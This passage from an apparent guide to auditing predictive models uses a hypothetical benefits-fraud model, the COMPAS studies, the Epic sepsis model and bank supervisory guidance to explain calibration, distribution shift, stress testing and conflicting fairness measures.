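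The correction doesn't change the order of the claims, so an agency that always investigates the top 500 would pick the same ones. Calibration matters when the agency uses the scores to weigh costs. Suppose an investigation costs $100 and stopping a wrongful claim saves $1,000. Investigating saves money on average only if the chance that the claim is wrongful is above 10%. If the agency treated a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance, it would expect each investigation to save $300 before costs, but the average would be only $73.

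The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to separate cases. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a wrongful claim and 0 for a correct one, and lower is better. It also needs a benchmark. Giving every held-out claim a score of 0.1 produces a Brier score of 0.09, so a model with a Brier score of 0.085 is only slightly better than using no information about individual claims.

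### The people who now decide

Old records can't show whether the model beats the investigators, because the investigators' verdicts are the labels and nobody checked the claims they passed over. In a fairer test, the model and the staff each pick 500 new claims from the same arrivals over a few months, and investigators review them without knowing which side picked them. Suppose 35 of the model's claims (7%) and 25 of the staff's (5%) are wrongful. If no claim is on both lists, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the test doesn't show which side picks better. Each side would need to pick about 2,200 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points.

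The auditor also has to decide what information to give the staff and the model. Staff may read notes or remember a similar case, while the model has only its inputs. Giving both the same information tests which uses it better. If the agency wants to know whether to replace its process, each should have the information it would have in practice.

### The COMPAS experiments

The best-known comparison of this kind tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it as based on 137 questions and giving scores from 1 to 10. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared it with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. The researchers randomly selected 1,000 of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and paid online participants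 to predict whether each would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short description of the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. Each judged 50 defendants and learned after every prediction whether it was right.

Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that 20 people judged each defendant and that their majority vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. The crowd and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. Exactly one of them was right on each of the other 308, so the overall rates imply that the crowd was right on 163 and COMPAS on 145. If each were equally likely to be right on those defendants, a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the crowd was better.

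A simple model using only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67% (GCN, 2018). GCN also reported that a team led by Cynthia Rudin of Duke University had matched COMPAS a year earlier with a few rules based on age, sex and previous convictions. Dressel and Farid concluded that their results cast doubt on the whole effort to predict reoffending by algorithm.

Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, disputed this conclusion using the same data. Bansak treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted that a defendant would reoffend as a probability, and found these probabilities poorly calibrated, with too many extreme values. The crowd's Brier score was 0.240, hardly better than the 0.25 from giving every defendant a probability of 48%, the share who reoffended. A logistic regression, a standard small model that adds up weighted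 inputs, scored between 0.203 and 0.222. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented the vote shares as probabilities.

Whether the logistic regression beat the crowd on AUC depended on how Bansak measured uncertainty. The crowd's AUC was 0.709. When Bansak drew a new random test set each time, the model's 95% interval was 0.694 to 0.751, which includes the crowd's result. When Bansak kept the crowd's 1,000 defendants and resampled only the training records, the interval was 0.735 to 0.742, which excludes it. The first method compares the model and the crowd on different defendants, and the second ignores the random variation from choosing those 1,000. A paired bootstrap over the 1,000 defendants would have avoided both problems.

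The two methods also differed in how often they made each kind of error. With a threshold of 0.5, the logistic regression wrongly predicted reoffending for about 18% to 26% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 32% for the crowd. But it missed 40% to 50% of those who did, compared with 34% for the crowd. Which method is better at that threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

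Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), with 645 participants and four data sets. With the original data and feedback after each answer, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, close to the first result. People did worse than the tools in the other three data sets, especially without feedback. When the task was to predict rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to 11% of defendants, people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same as a rule that predicted no rearrest for anyone.

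Lin and colleagues also tested what would happen if a government could supervise only some offenders. In one data set, 9% of offenders returned to prison. Participants who received fuller descriptions but no feedback ranked these offenders by risk, and the half they considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned. The riskiest half included 74% of them when the existing tool did the ranking and 80% when the researchers' logistic regression did.

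Dressel and Farid rejected the criticism that feedback made their experiment unrealistic, telling Scientific American that people who make these predictions in real life have more experience than the online participants. None of these experiments tested judges, so they can't show whether courts decide better with COMPAS. They do show that a model that predicts better than people in one setting may not do so in another. Most of these data also record rearrests, which depend on policing as well as on people's behavior.

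### Simple and complex models on tables of data

In the Broward County data, a more complex model did little better than logistic regression. Bansak compared the regression with boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, using the same seven inputs for both. The AUC intervals were 0.694 to 0.751 for the regression and 0.705 to 0.764 for the trees. The trees were slightly better calibrated.

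More information can improve predictions even when a more complex formula doesn't. Lin and colleagues gave their logistic regression ten further facts about each offender, such as employment and substance use, and it got better at ranking offenders by risk. Accuracy barely changed, because so few people had a risk above 50% that the best yes-or-no prediction was nearly always no. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the extra facts were useless.

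When Kapoor and Narayanan reran studies that predicted civil war and corrected the leakage, the complex models lost their advantage. This is another reason to try a small model first, though it doesn't show that small models are always better. For the agency, the auditor should fit both a logistic regression and boosted trees to all the legitimate inputs, with the same training records and similar tuning. If only the trees beat the three-variable rule, the relevant patterns probably involve combinations of inputs.

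### Equally accurate models that treat people differently

The crowd and COMPAS were about equally accurate but disagreed about 308 people. Two models can also be about equally accurate and disagree about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) illustrates this with two models that are both right for 80% of people but differ in their individual predictions and in how they treat groups.

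An auditor can test whether equally accurate models flag different claimants by refitting the agency's model 100 times with different random numbers or resampled training records. All the versions might have an AUC of about 0.74, while any two agree on only 400 of the 500 claims each would flag. Whether claimants flagged by only some versions face an investigation would then depend on which version the agency happened to keep. The auditor can report how many such claimants there are, and the agency might send borderline cases to a second check.

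Multiplicity also matters for discrimination law. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how US disparate-impact cases worked at the time. A plaintiff first showed that a practice produced unequal results. The defendant could answer that the practice served a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff could then win by presenting an alternative that met the need equally well with less disparity.

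Defendants may argue that a fairer model must be less accurate. Laufer and colleagues tested this argument mathematically. They measure a model's usefulness as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates and λ sets how heavily false positives count. For a fixed set of people, and allowing some random decisions, they prove that an equally useful alternative with equal selection rates exists whenever U is no higher than

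U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of positive cases in each group, with b₁ the higher. Suppose that among 10,000 new claims, 32 of the 800 from the minority (4%) and 168 of the 9,200 others (1.8%) are wrongful. A perfect model would flag only those claims. To equalise the flag rates, it would also have to flag about 200 correct claims from the majority, which gives a U* of 0.98 if λ = 1. The agency's model has a U of about 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, so its level of accuracy does not require the disparity. However, the proof constructs its alternative using the true outcomes, which are not available to a real model in advance.

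Finding a usable alternative takes a search, which Laufer and colleagues tried on a public set of US census records. They refitted a model up to 100 times on resampled training data, chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups on separate evaluation data, and measured it again on test data. Refitting more times reduced the gap on average without making the model less useful. They also show that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computation, but a method with full information about the population can efficiently get very close.

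Part of the chosen model's advantage may be luck, as with any model chosen for its score. If 100 unrelated models each had a true flag rate of 12% for the minority group, the lowest rate among them on the group's 80 held-out claims would probably be only about 4%. Refitted versions of one model would vary less, but the auditor still needs new claims to check the chosen model. The auditor can compare flag rates on all the new claims, because that doesn't require labels, but checking accuracy still requires investigations.

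Good figures on existing data are also easy to manufacture. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a rule that selects everyone with a positive label in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but it is useless. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how it can reasonably be projected to perform on future cases. They note that a court has no held-out data for making this projection. An auditor who can collect fresh claims is better placed to make it.

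New data can also make developers look negligent in hindsight. Two models may seem equally fair during development until later cases show that one is worse. Laufer and colleagues argue that past development choices should be judged on the data available at the time, but that decisions about what to use next are most accurate when based on all the data. An audit report should separate its finding on whether the developers chose reasonably from its finding on which model to use now.

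### Public leaderboards

A high place on a public leaderboard, which ranks models on shared test cases, doesn't prove that a vendor's model is good enough for the agency. The test cases differ from the agency's own in their people, labels and share of positive cases, and the ranking doesn't account for how many claims the agency can investigate. Even within Broward County, COMPAS's 65% accuracy for any rearrest was a better result than its 89% for violent rearrest, because predicting no rearrest for anyone would have been right 52% of the time for any rearrest and 89% for violent rearrest.

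The model may also have seen the test cases in training, as happened with Tabula-8B. A leaderboard is still a reasonable way to choose which models to try, since the better models in the image study by Recht and colleagues mostly stayed ahead on new images. The agency should then test the candidates alongside its current model and the three-variable rule, using the same local claims for all of them.

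### What US bank supervisors ask for

Banks have used models to make lending decisions for decades. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued detailed joint guidance on checking these models. It is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The OCC's version (2011) divides validation into an evaluation of the model's design, ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of its outputs with what later happened.

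As part of monitoring, banks were to benchmark a model by comparing its inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models, and to investigate any discrepancies. The supervisors warned that a discrepancy doesn't prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction, and that close agreement can give false comfort. Banks were also to track cases where staff overruled the model. If those decisions consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision.

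Banks were to compare forecasts with real outcomes from a period that the developers had not used, and check whether the outcomes fell within the expected range. The supervisors did not accept good results on held-out data as a substitute. A separate Federal Reserve letter, SR 15-18, which U.S. Bank quotes in a presentation, called for "benchmark or challenger models" for all material portfolios. A challenger is a rival model that a bank builds to test the one in use.

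On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Part of ongoing monitoring | One way to assess a model's design |
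| Comparison with outcomes | Core element, including tests on a later or separate period | Core element, in whatever form suits the model |
| Replacing a model with an adjusted version | Test both against real outcomes | No equivalent under outcomes or monitoring |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Models from vendors | Check them against the bank's own outcomes | Monitor them and analyse outcomes |

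The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank's poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional machine-learning models but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions themselves).

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at those excluded systems, which it groups with other AI as "super intelligence". The April principles still apply to other models, according to a footnote. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) states that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

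Auditors outside banking can still use criteria from the 2011 text, which is more specific than its replacement. At the benefits agency, for example, an auditor could require version 4 of the model to outperform version 3 on the same new claims before the agency adopts it.

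## How does the model behave on data unlike its training data?

The benefits agency plans to start using its model in a district that has its own claim form. Investigators there have already checked 1,500 claims in the usual way and judged 150 of them wrongful. The auditor runs the model on these claims and gets an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.74 on the held-out claims. Allowing for chance in both figures, the true drop is probably between 0.02 and 0.14.

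The held-out test was sound, but the developers drew its claims at random from the same records as the training claims. A good result therefore does not show how well the model would work in another district or, for a medical model, another hospital. Cases that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution data. A stress test runs the model on such cases, or on difficult or extreme ones.

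### Three kinds of change

If x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome, data can change in three basic ways:

| What changes | In symbols | Example at the agency | Detectable without new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | P(x) changes, P(y given x) does not | A factory closes, and more claimants have had a recent fall in income | Yes |
| How common the outcome is (label shift) | P(y) changes, P(x given y) does not | 10% of the investigated claims are wrongful, but only 2% of new ones | Partly, under an assumption |
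| The relation between the two (concept shift) | P(y given x) changes | The agency starts to count a lodger's rent as income | No |

The auditor can check for a change in the inputs by comparing old and new claims, using the same methods as for checking representativeness. This comparison does not show whether the model's performance has got worse, because the model may work just as well on the new mix of claimants.

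The number of claims the model flags also changes when wrongful claims become more or less common. Without the letters to employers, the model flags 35% of wrongful claims and 10% of correct ones. If a share π of new claims is wrongful, it will flag 0.35π + 0.10(1 − π) of them. Suppose it flags 10.5% of 10,000 new claims. Then π = (0.105 − 0.10) / (0.35 − 0.10), or 2%. This estimate could be off by almost five percentage points, mainly because the 10% figure is itself an estimate from the held-out data. An auditor could therefore distinguish 2% from 10%, but not from 5%. The calculation also assumes that new claims resemble old ones within each group, wrongful and correct. If a new form raises everyone's scores, the formula will overestimate the share of wrongful claims.

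The relation between the inputs and the correct labels can change while the inputs and scores stay the same. If a new rule makes a claim by a household with a lodger wrongful, the household may still fill in the form exactly as it did last year and get the same score. The auditor can learn of the rule by asking staff, but needs new labels to measure how much worse the model has become.

Real changes often affect both the inputs and what they mean. For example, the new district's form asks for weekly income instead of monthly, and it has no question about recent changes in income. The inputs therefore look different, and an income of 400 no longer means what it meant in the training data.

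### The Epic sepsis model in other hospitals

External validation tests a finished model on cases from places that supplied none of its training data. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, which relied partly on what doctors already suspected, did badly in such tests. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled external results from a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70.

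The results behind that average vary widely. The review's heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means almost none of the variation between the results was due to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests. The lowest figure matches the Michigan result that excluded scores produced after staff had begun to test for or treat sepsis, so part of the range probably comes from how researchers tested the model rather than where they tested it.

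Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It beat the first version at all four. They also worked out the score at which each system would have to raise an alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

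| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A good AUC at several sites therefore doesn't justify using the same threshold at all of them. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth.

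All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before the study began, so the results don't show how well an unadjusted copy would work. The study's definition of sepsis also depended on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and the alerts may have influenced those orders. Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system test the model locally. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

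### What benchmarks of tabular data show

Most decision models work on tables of records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner and Popović, 2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, health and education, each with test data that differ by design from the training data. Models that were more accurate on data like their training data were generally more accurate on the changed data. The drop in accuracy from the first kind of data to the second was strongly related to how much the frequency of the outcome had changed. Special training methods could reduce the drop, but they made models less accurate on data like their training data.

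Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, repeated the exercise with nine newer models. A tabular foundation model learns from a very large number of tables in advance, and can then make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without being refitted. They used three of the TableShift tasks:

- predicting who votes, with the southern US states kept for the test
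- predicting high lead levels in children's blood, with a test on households at a different level of poverty
- predicting who repays a home-equity loan, with a different share of repayers in the test

The reported drops in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, though a few results improved slightly. The lead task had the largest drops and the voting task the smallest. Models that scored higher on familiar data also tended to score higher on changed data, but their drops were not consistently smaller. The loan results are unreliable because the test on familiar data had only 278 cases, which makes its AUC uncertain by at least 0.06 in either direction.

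The agency can't predict its own drop from such benchmarks, because the size of the drop depends more on what changes than on which model the agency uses. The drop in the new district is 0.08, which is larger than any that Loza and colleagues report.

### Models that differ only when the data change

Across the different types of model compared in the benchmarks, better held-out results go with better results on other data. This pattern can disappear among models that one development team would regard as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models the developers get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training.

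They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first, and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, follows

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so the two versions fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and 15% in the second. More data from the first weeks would not help to choose between them, but outside knowledge of how long patients stay infectious would.

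With underspecification, some models are sound and others are not, and held-out results don't distinguish them. A shortcut that works on the training data is a different problem, because every well-trained model would have the same fault. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and learning to look for the ink improves a model's results on held-out photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test to tell such models apart:

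- **Performance by stratum.** The tester divides ordinary test data by a characteristic such as skin type and compares the results.
- **Performance under shift.** The tester measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as photographs from another camera.
- **Paired inputs.** The tester changes one thing about a case and checks whether the output changes as it should. Averages can hide faults that these pairs reveal.

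One experiment compared 50 image-recognition models whose training differed only in the random starting numbers. On ordinary held-out photographs, their accuracy was nearly identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so some models were right on about 15% of them and others on about 25%. The small differences in held-out accuracy did not predict which models would be more accurate on the pixelated photographs.

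Another experiment used hospital records, which makes it closer to the agency's situation. The researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and all had similar held-out scores. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in the random numbers used in training mostly changed their decisions for different patients and times. A version trained without the time of day did equally well on held-out data, which suggests that developers can sometimes remove such a weakness without reducing ordinary performance.

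Later work considers what testers should do about this. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an estimate that 86% of medical-imaging classification papers had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming that their model was better. That estimate ignored the variation between random starts, and simulations that included it showed that researchers need stronger evidence before calling one model better than another. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) sets out mathematically the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) instead narrows the choice by building doctors' experience into the model, with prostate cancer as a case study.

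Some methods estimate a model's performance on new data from its outputs alone, which avoids the need for new labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested such methods and found that they failed on data where subgroup membership was strongly but misleadingly linked to the label. They did not fail in this way when the subgroups lacked such a link. The methods are therefore least reliable when the model has learned a shortcut, which is when an auditor most needs a warning.

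### A test suite for the benefits model

D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as a check on an explicit promise about how the model will behave. The auditor and the agency should therefore write down the expected results before running the tests. For the agency they might agree on these:

| Test | Cases | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Later period | Fit on earlier years, test on the next one | AUC of at least 0.70 each year |
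| New place | Fit without one district, test on it, and repeat for each | AUC of at least 0.70 in each district |
| Boundary values | Income exactly at the entitlement limit, and a dollar either side | No jump in the score unless the rules have one |
| Impossible values | Negative income, a household of zero people | No score, and a message to staff |
| Missing fields | Real claims with one field blanked out at a time | AUC falls by no more than 0.03, or the system gives no score |
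| Changes that should not matter | Street name in capitals, children listed in another order | Score moves by less than 0.01 |
| Changes that should matter | Declared income falls further below the tax record | Score does not fall |

The first two tests require the data and the ability to refit the model. The others require only the ability to submit claims and see the scores, although measuring a fall in AUC also requires labels.

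The auditor should split the data according to how the agency will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular data sets, illustrates this with a set of card payment records. A random split can be used if the goal is to find fraud among past payments, but a model meant to stop fraud in new payments has to be tested on later ones, because a random split would make some models look better than they are. In two of the benchmark's data sets with grouped records, the wrong kind of split drastically changed the ranking of the models. For tests over time, the benchmark uses several cut-off dates instead of one, so an unusual month has less influence on the result.

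The model fails the test for new places in the new district. The district has only 150 wrongful claims, so the 95% interval for the AUC runs from about 0.61 to 0.71, and the auditor should report this uncertainty along with the failure. The model also flags 19% of the district's correct claims, compared with 10% elsewhere. An auditor who checked only the AUC could have missed this difference.

To test whether the form is responsible, the auditor rewrites the 4,000 held-out claims as the district's form would have recorded them, with weekly incomes and no answer about recent changes. The AUC on these claims drops from 0.74 to 0.68, so the form probably accounts for most of the difference. The auditor then converts the district's own incomes to monthly amounts, which raises the AUC there from 0.66 to 0.71. The agency can make that conversion automatically, but to recover the rest it would probably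 have to add the missing question to the form. *TabFSBench* (2025) notes that earlier benchmarks had little coverage of changes like this, in which whole fields appear or disappear.

A few claims score just under the 0.3 threshold, and an extra dollar of income can push some of them over it even if the model is working properly. The auditor should therefore report how far the scores moved as well as how many claims crossed the threshold. Paired tests can also produce claims that no real person would make. If the auditor raises a household from two people to six but leaves the number of children at zero, an odd score is weak evidence of how the model scores real families.

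Finally, the auditor should run the suite on about ten versions of the model, each refitted with a different random seed. If version 3 passes but four of the ten fail, the pass was partly luck, and the model could fail the next time the agency retrains it. A stress-test result therefore applies only to the version tested, not to the method that produced it.

### Which changes to test for

Data can change in endless ways, so no suite of stress tests can be complete. Passing some tests also doesn't guarantee much about the others. Among models with similar held-out results, D'Amour and colleagues often found only a weak link between performance on one stress test and performance on another. A sceptic could conclude that passing a suite is weak evidence about problems its designers didn't think of.

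The best approach is to derive the tests from foreseeable uses. The agency knows that it will expand to new districts, that the entitlement rules change every April, and that a recession would bring in first-time claimants. Auditors can test for each of these changes and state in the report that the results don't cover any others. D'Amour and colleagues similarly favour well-designed tests for a particular application over standard benchmarks.

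The quality of such a suite depends on who writes the list of changes, because developers may leave out those they expect the model to handle badly. An auditor can ask front-line staff for their own lists. The auditor can also look up what changed at the agency over the past ten years and check how many of those changes a list written at the start would have included. If it would have missed half of them, the new list is probably missing many too, and the agency needs a way to deal with unfamiliar claims when they arrive.

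### When the system should refuse a case

A model's valid range covers the kinds of cases on which it has performed acceptably in tests. The system should not score a claim that contains an impossible value, lacks a field the model needs, or comes from a place or period on which the model performed unacceptably in tests. It should therefore not score any claim from the new district until the agency fixes the income field.

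The agency must still decide claims that the model does not score. If it sends them all straight to an investigator, people in the new district will be investigated more often because of the form they were given. The agency should instead handle these claims as it did before it had the model.

Refusing cases can have serious consequences. On Epic's advice, hospitals disregard the new sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because early scores varied too much. At the four health systems, this left between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases without a usable score before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues excluded those cases when they calculated the AUCs. An auditor should therefore report how many cases the system refuses and what happens to them, since refusing hard cases can make a model look more accurate.

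Fixed rules catch only the problems that somebody anticipated. More general methods use the model to measure how unusual new data are. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared 15 such methods and a new one on 14 data sets, using tabular foundation models. They counted a change in the data as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, as it did on seven data sets. They set each method to raise a false alarm on 5% of batches of data similar to the training data.

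Several methods detected most of the harmful changes but also flagged harmless ones. One of them, which measures how far new cases are from the most similar familiar ones, flagged six of the seven harmful changes at least 95% of the time, but also flagged five of the seven harmless ones practically every time. On one data set, the model was 9.4 points more accurate on the new data, yet 12 of the 15 existing methods flagged the change practically every time.

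The new method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a set of familiar, labelled cases. If the new batch is also familiar, these aims conflict and the model makes more errors on the labelled cases. If the batch is unfamiliar, they conflict less, so CALD flags a batch when the error on the labelled cases is unusually low. With one of the two foundation models, it detected six of the seven harmful changes at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. But it also flagged two harmless changes almost every time.

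Nguyen and colleagues explain why no method of this kind can be perfect. A drop in accuracy depends on whether more cases fall where the model makes mistakes, but the method reacts to changes anywhere in the inputs. They also exclude cases where only the frequency of the outcome changes, or only its relation to the inputs. An alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels, but the lack of one does not show that the model still works.

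Their methods also judged batches of 128 cases, while the agency must decide one claim at a time. Suppose 1% of new claims are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 claims, it would refuse 585, of which only 90 would be unfamiliar.

The detector needs testing too, and this test can go wrong. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUC of 0.326, worse than guessing, when the supposedly unfamiliar type of document was among the familiar examples used to set it up. The AUC rose to 0.911 when the researchers removed that type from the examples. If the agency tests a detector on claims from the new district, it must first make sure that none of them are in the training data.

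### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning in use, providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Where appropriate, security measures must cover attacks such as tampering with training data.

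For a system like the agency's, these duties would start in December 2027, as for Article 10. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no stress tests, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

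The article also doesn't specify which data providers should use to measure the stated accuracy. A provider could report the AUC of 0.74 and leave out the district where it is 0.66, although that would fit badly with the duty to perform consistently. An auditor can require the instructions to list the districts, years and form used for each figure, and to include the worst result from the test suite.

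## Do the outputs differ between groups?

The benefits agency's model scores 10,000 new claims in the districts where it is already in use. It flags 920 of the 9,200 claims from the majority group (10%) and 120 of the 800 from the minority group (15%). An auditor can't tell from these two percentages whether the model is unfair, because it may treat the groups equally by one measure and unequally by another.

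### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest comparison is between selection rates. A selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. At the agency, that outcome is not being flagged, so the rates are 90% and 85%. To calculate them, the auditor needs to know only who was flagged and which group each person belongs to.

Error rates compare people whose true outcome is the same. Suppose 168 majority claims and 32 minority claims are wrongful, and the model flags 58 of those in the majority and 12 of those in the minority. It also flags 862 correct claims in the majority and 108 in the minority.

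The third comparison checks whether a score means the same thing for every group. If the scores are calibrated across groups, a claim scoring 0.4 is equally likely to be wrongful whichever group the claimant belongs to. A related check compares precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrongful, which can differ between groups even when the scores are calibrated. If one group's flagged claims mostly score 0.35 and another's mostly score 0.6, the second group's flags will be right more often.

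| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims flagged | 10% | 15% |
| Share of correct claims flagged (false positive rate) | 9.5% | 14.1% |
| Share of wrongful claims flagged (true positive rate) | 35% | 38% |
| Share of flagged claims that are wrongful (precision) | 6.3% | 10% |

Among claimants whose claims are correct, those in the minority group are about one and a half times as likely as others to be investigated. But flagged minority claims are more likely to be wrongful than other flagged claims, so the agency could argue that the model is, if anything, too lenient towards the group. This difference in precision is based on only 12 wrongful claims and could be due to chance. The difference in false positive rates is more certain, at 4.5 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 2 to 7.

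### Why the measures conflict

This conflict may remain even with better engineering. Suppose a model checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups, with 100 wrongful claims in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, it catches 60% of the wrongful claims, and half of its flags are right. In group A, it therefore flags 60 wrongful claims and 60 correct ones, or 6.7% of the 900 correct claims. In group B, it flags 120 wrongful claims and 120 correct ones, or 15% of the 800 correct claims.

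The general formula follows the same steps. Let p be the base rate (the share of a group's claims that are wrongful), TPR the true positive rate and PPV the precision. Out of N claims, the model flags TPR × p × N wrongful ones. For each of these it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV correct ones. Dividing by the number of correct claims, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

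If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a model that never flags a correct claim and one that flags nobody. The agency can choose which measures to equalise, but each choice makes others unequal:

| Made equal | Claims flagged, A and B | False positive rate | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
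| Precision and true positive rate | 12%, 24% | 6.7%, 15% | 60%, 60% | 50%, 50% |
| Both error rates | 15%, 20% | 10%, 10% | 60%, 60% | 40%, 60% |
| Share flagged | 15%, 15% | 10%, 6.3% | 60%, 50% | 40%, 67% |

For the first row to hold, the model must also be worse at telling wrongful claims from valid ones in group B, because it catches the same share of wrongful claims there as in the other group but has more than twice the false alarm rate.

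*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so even with equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times as high. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at the higher threshold they preferred.

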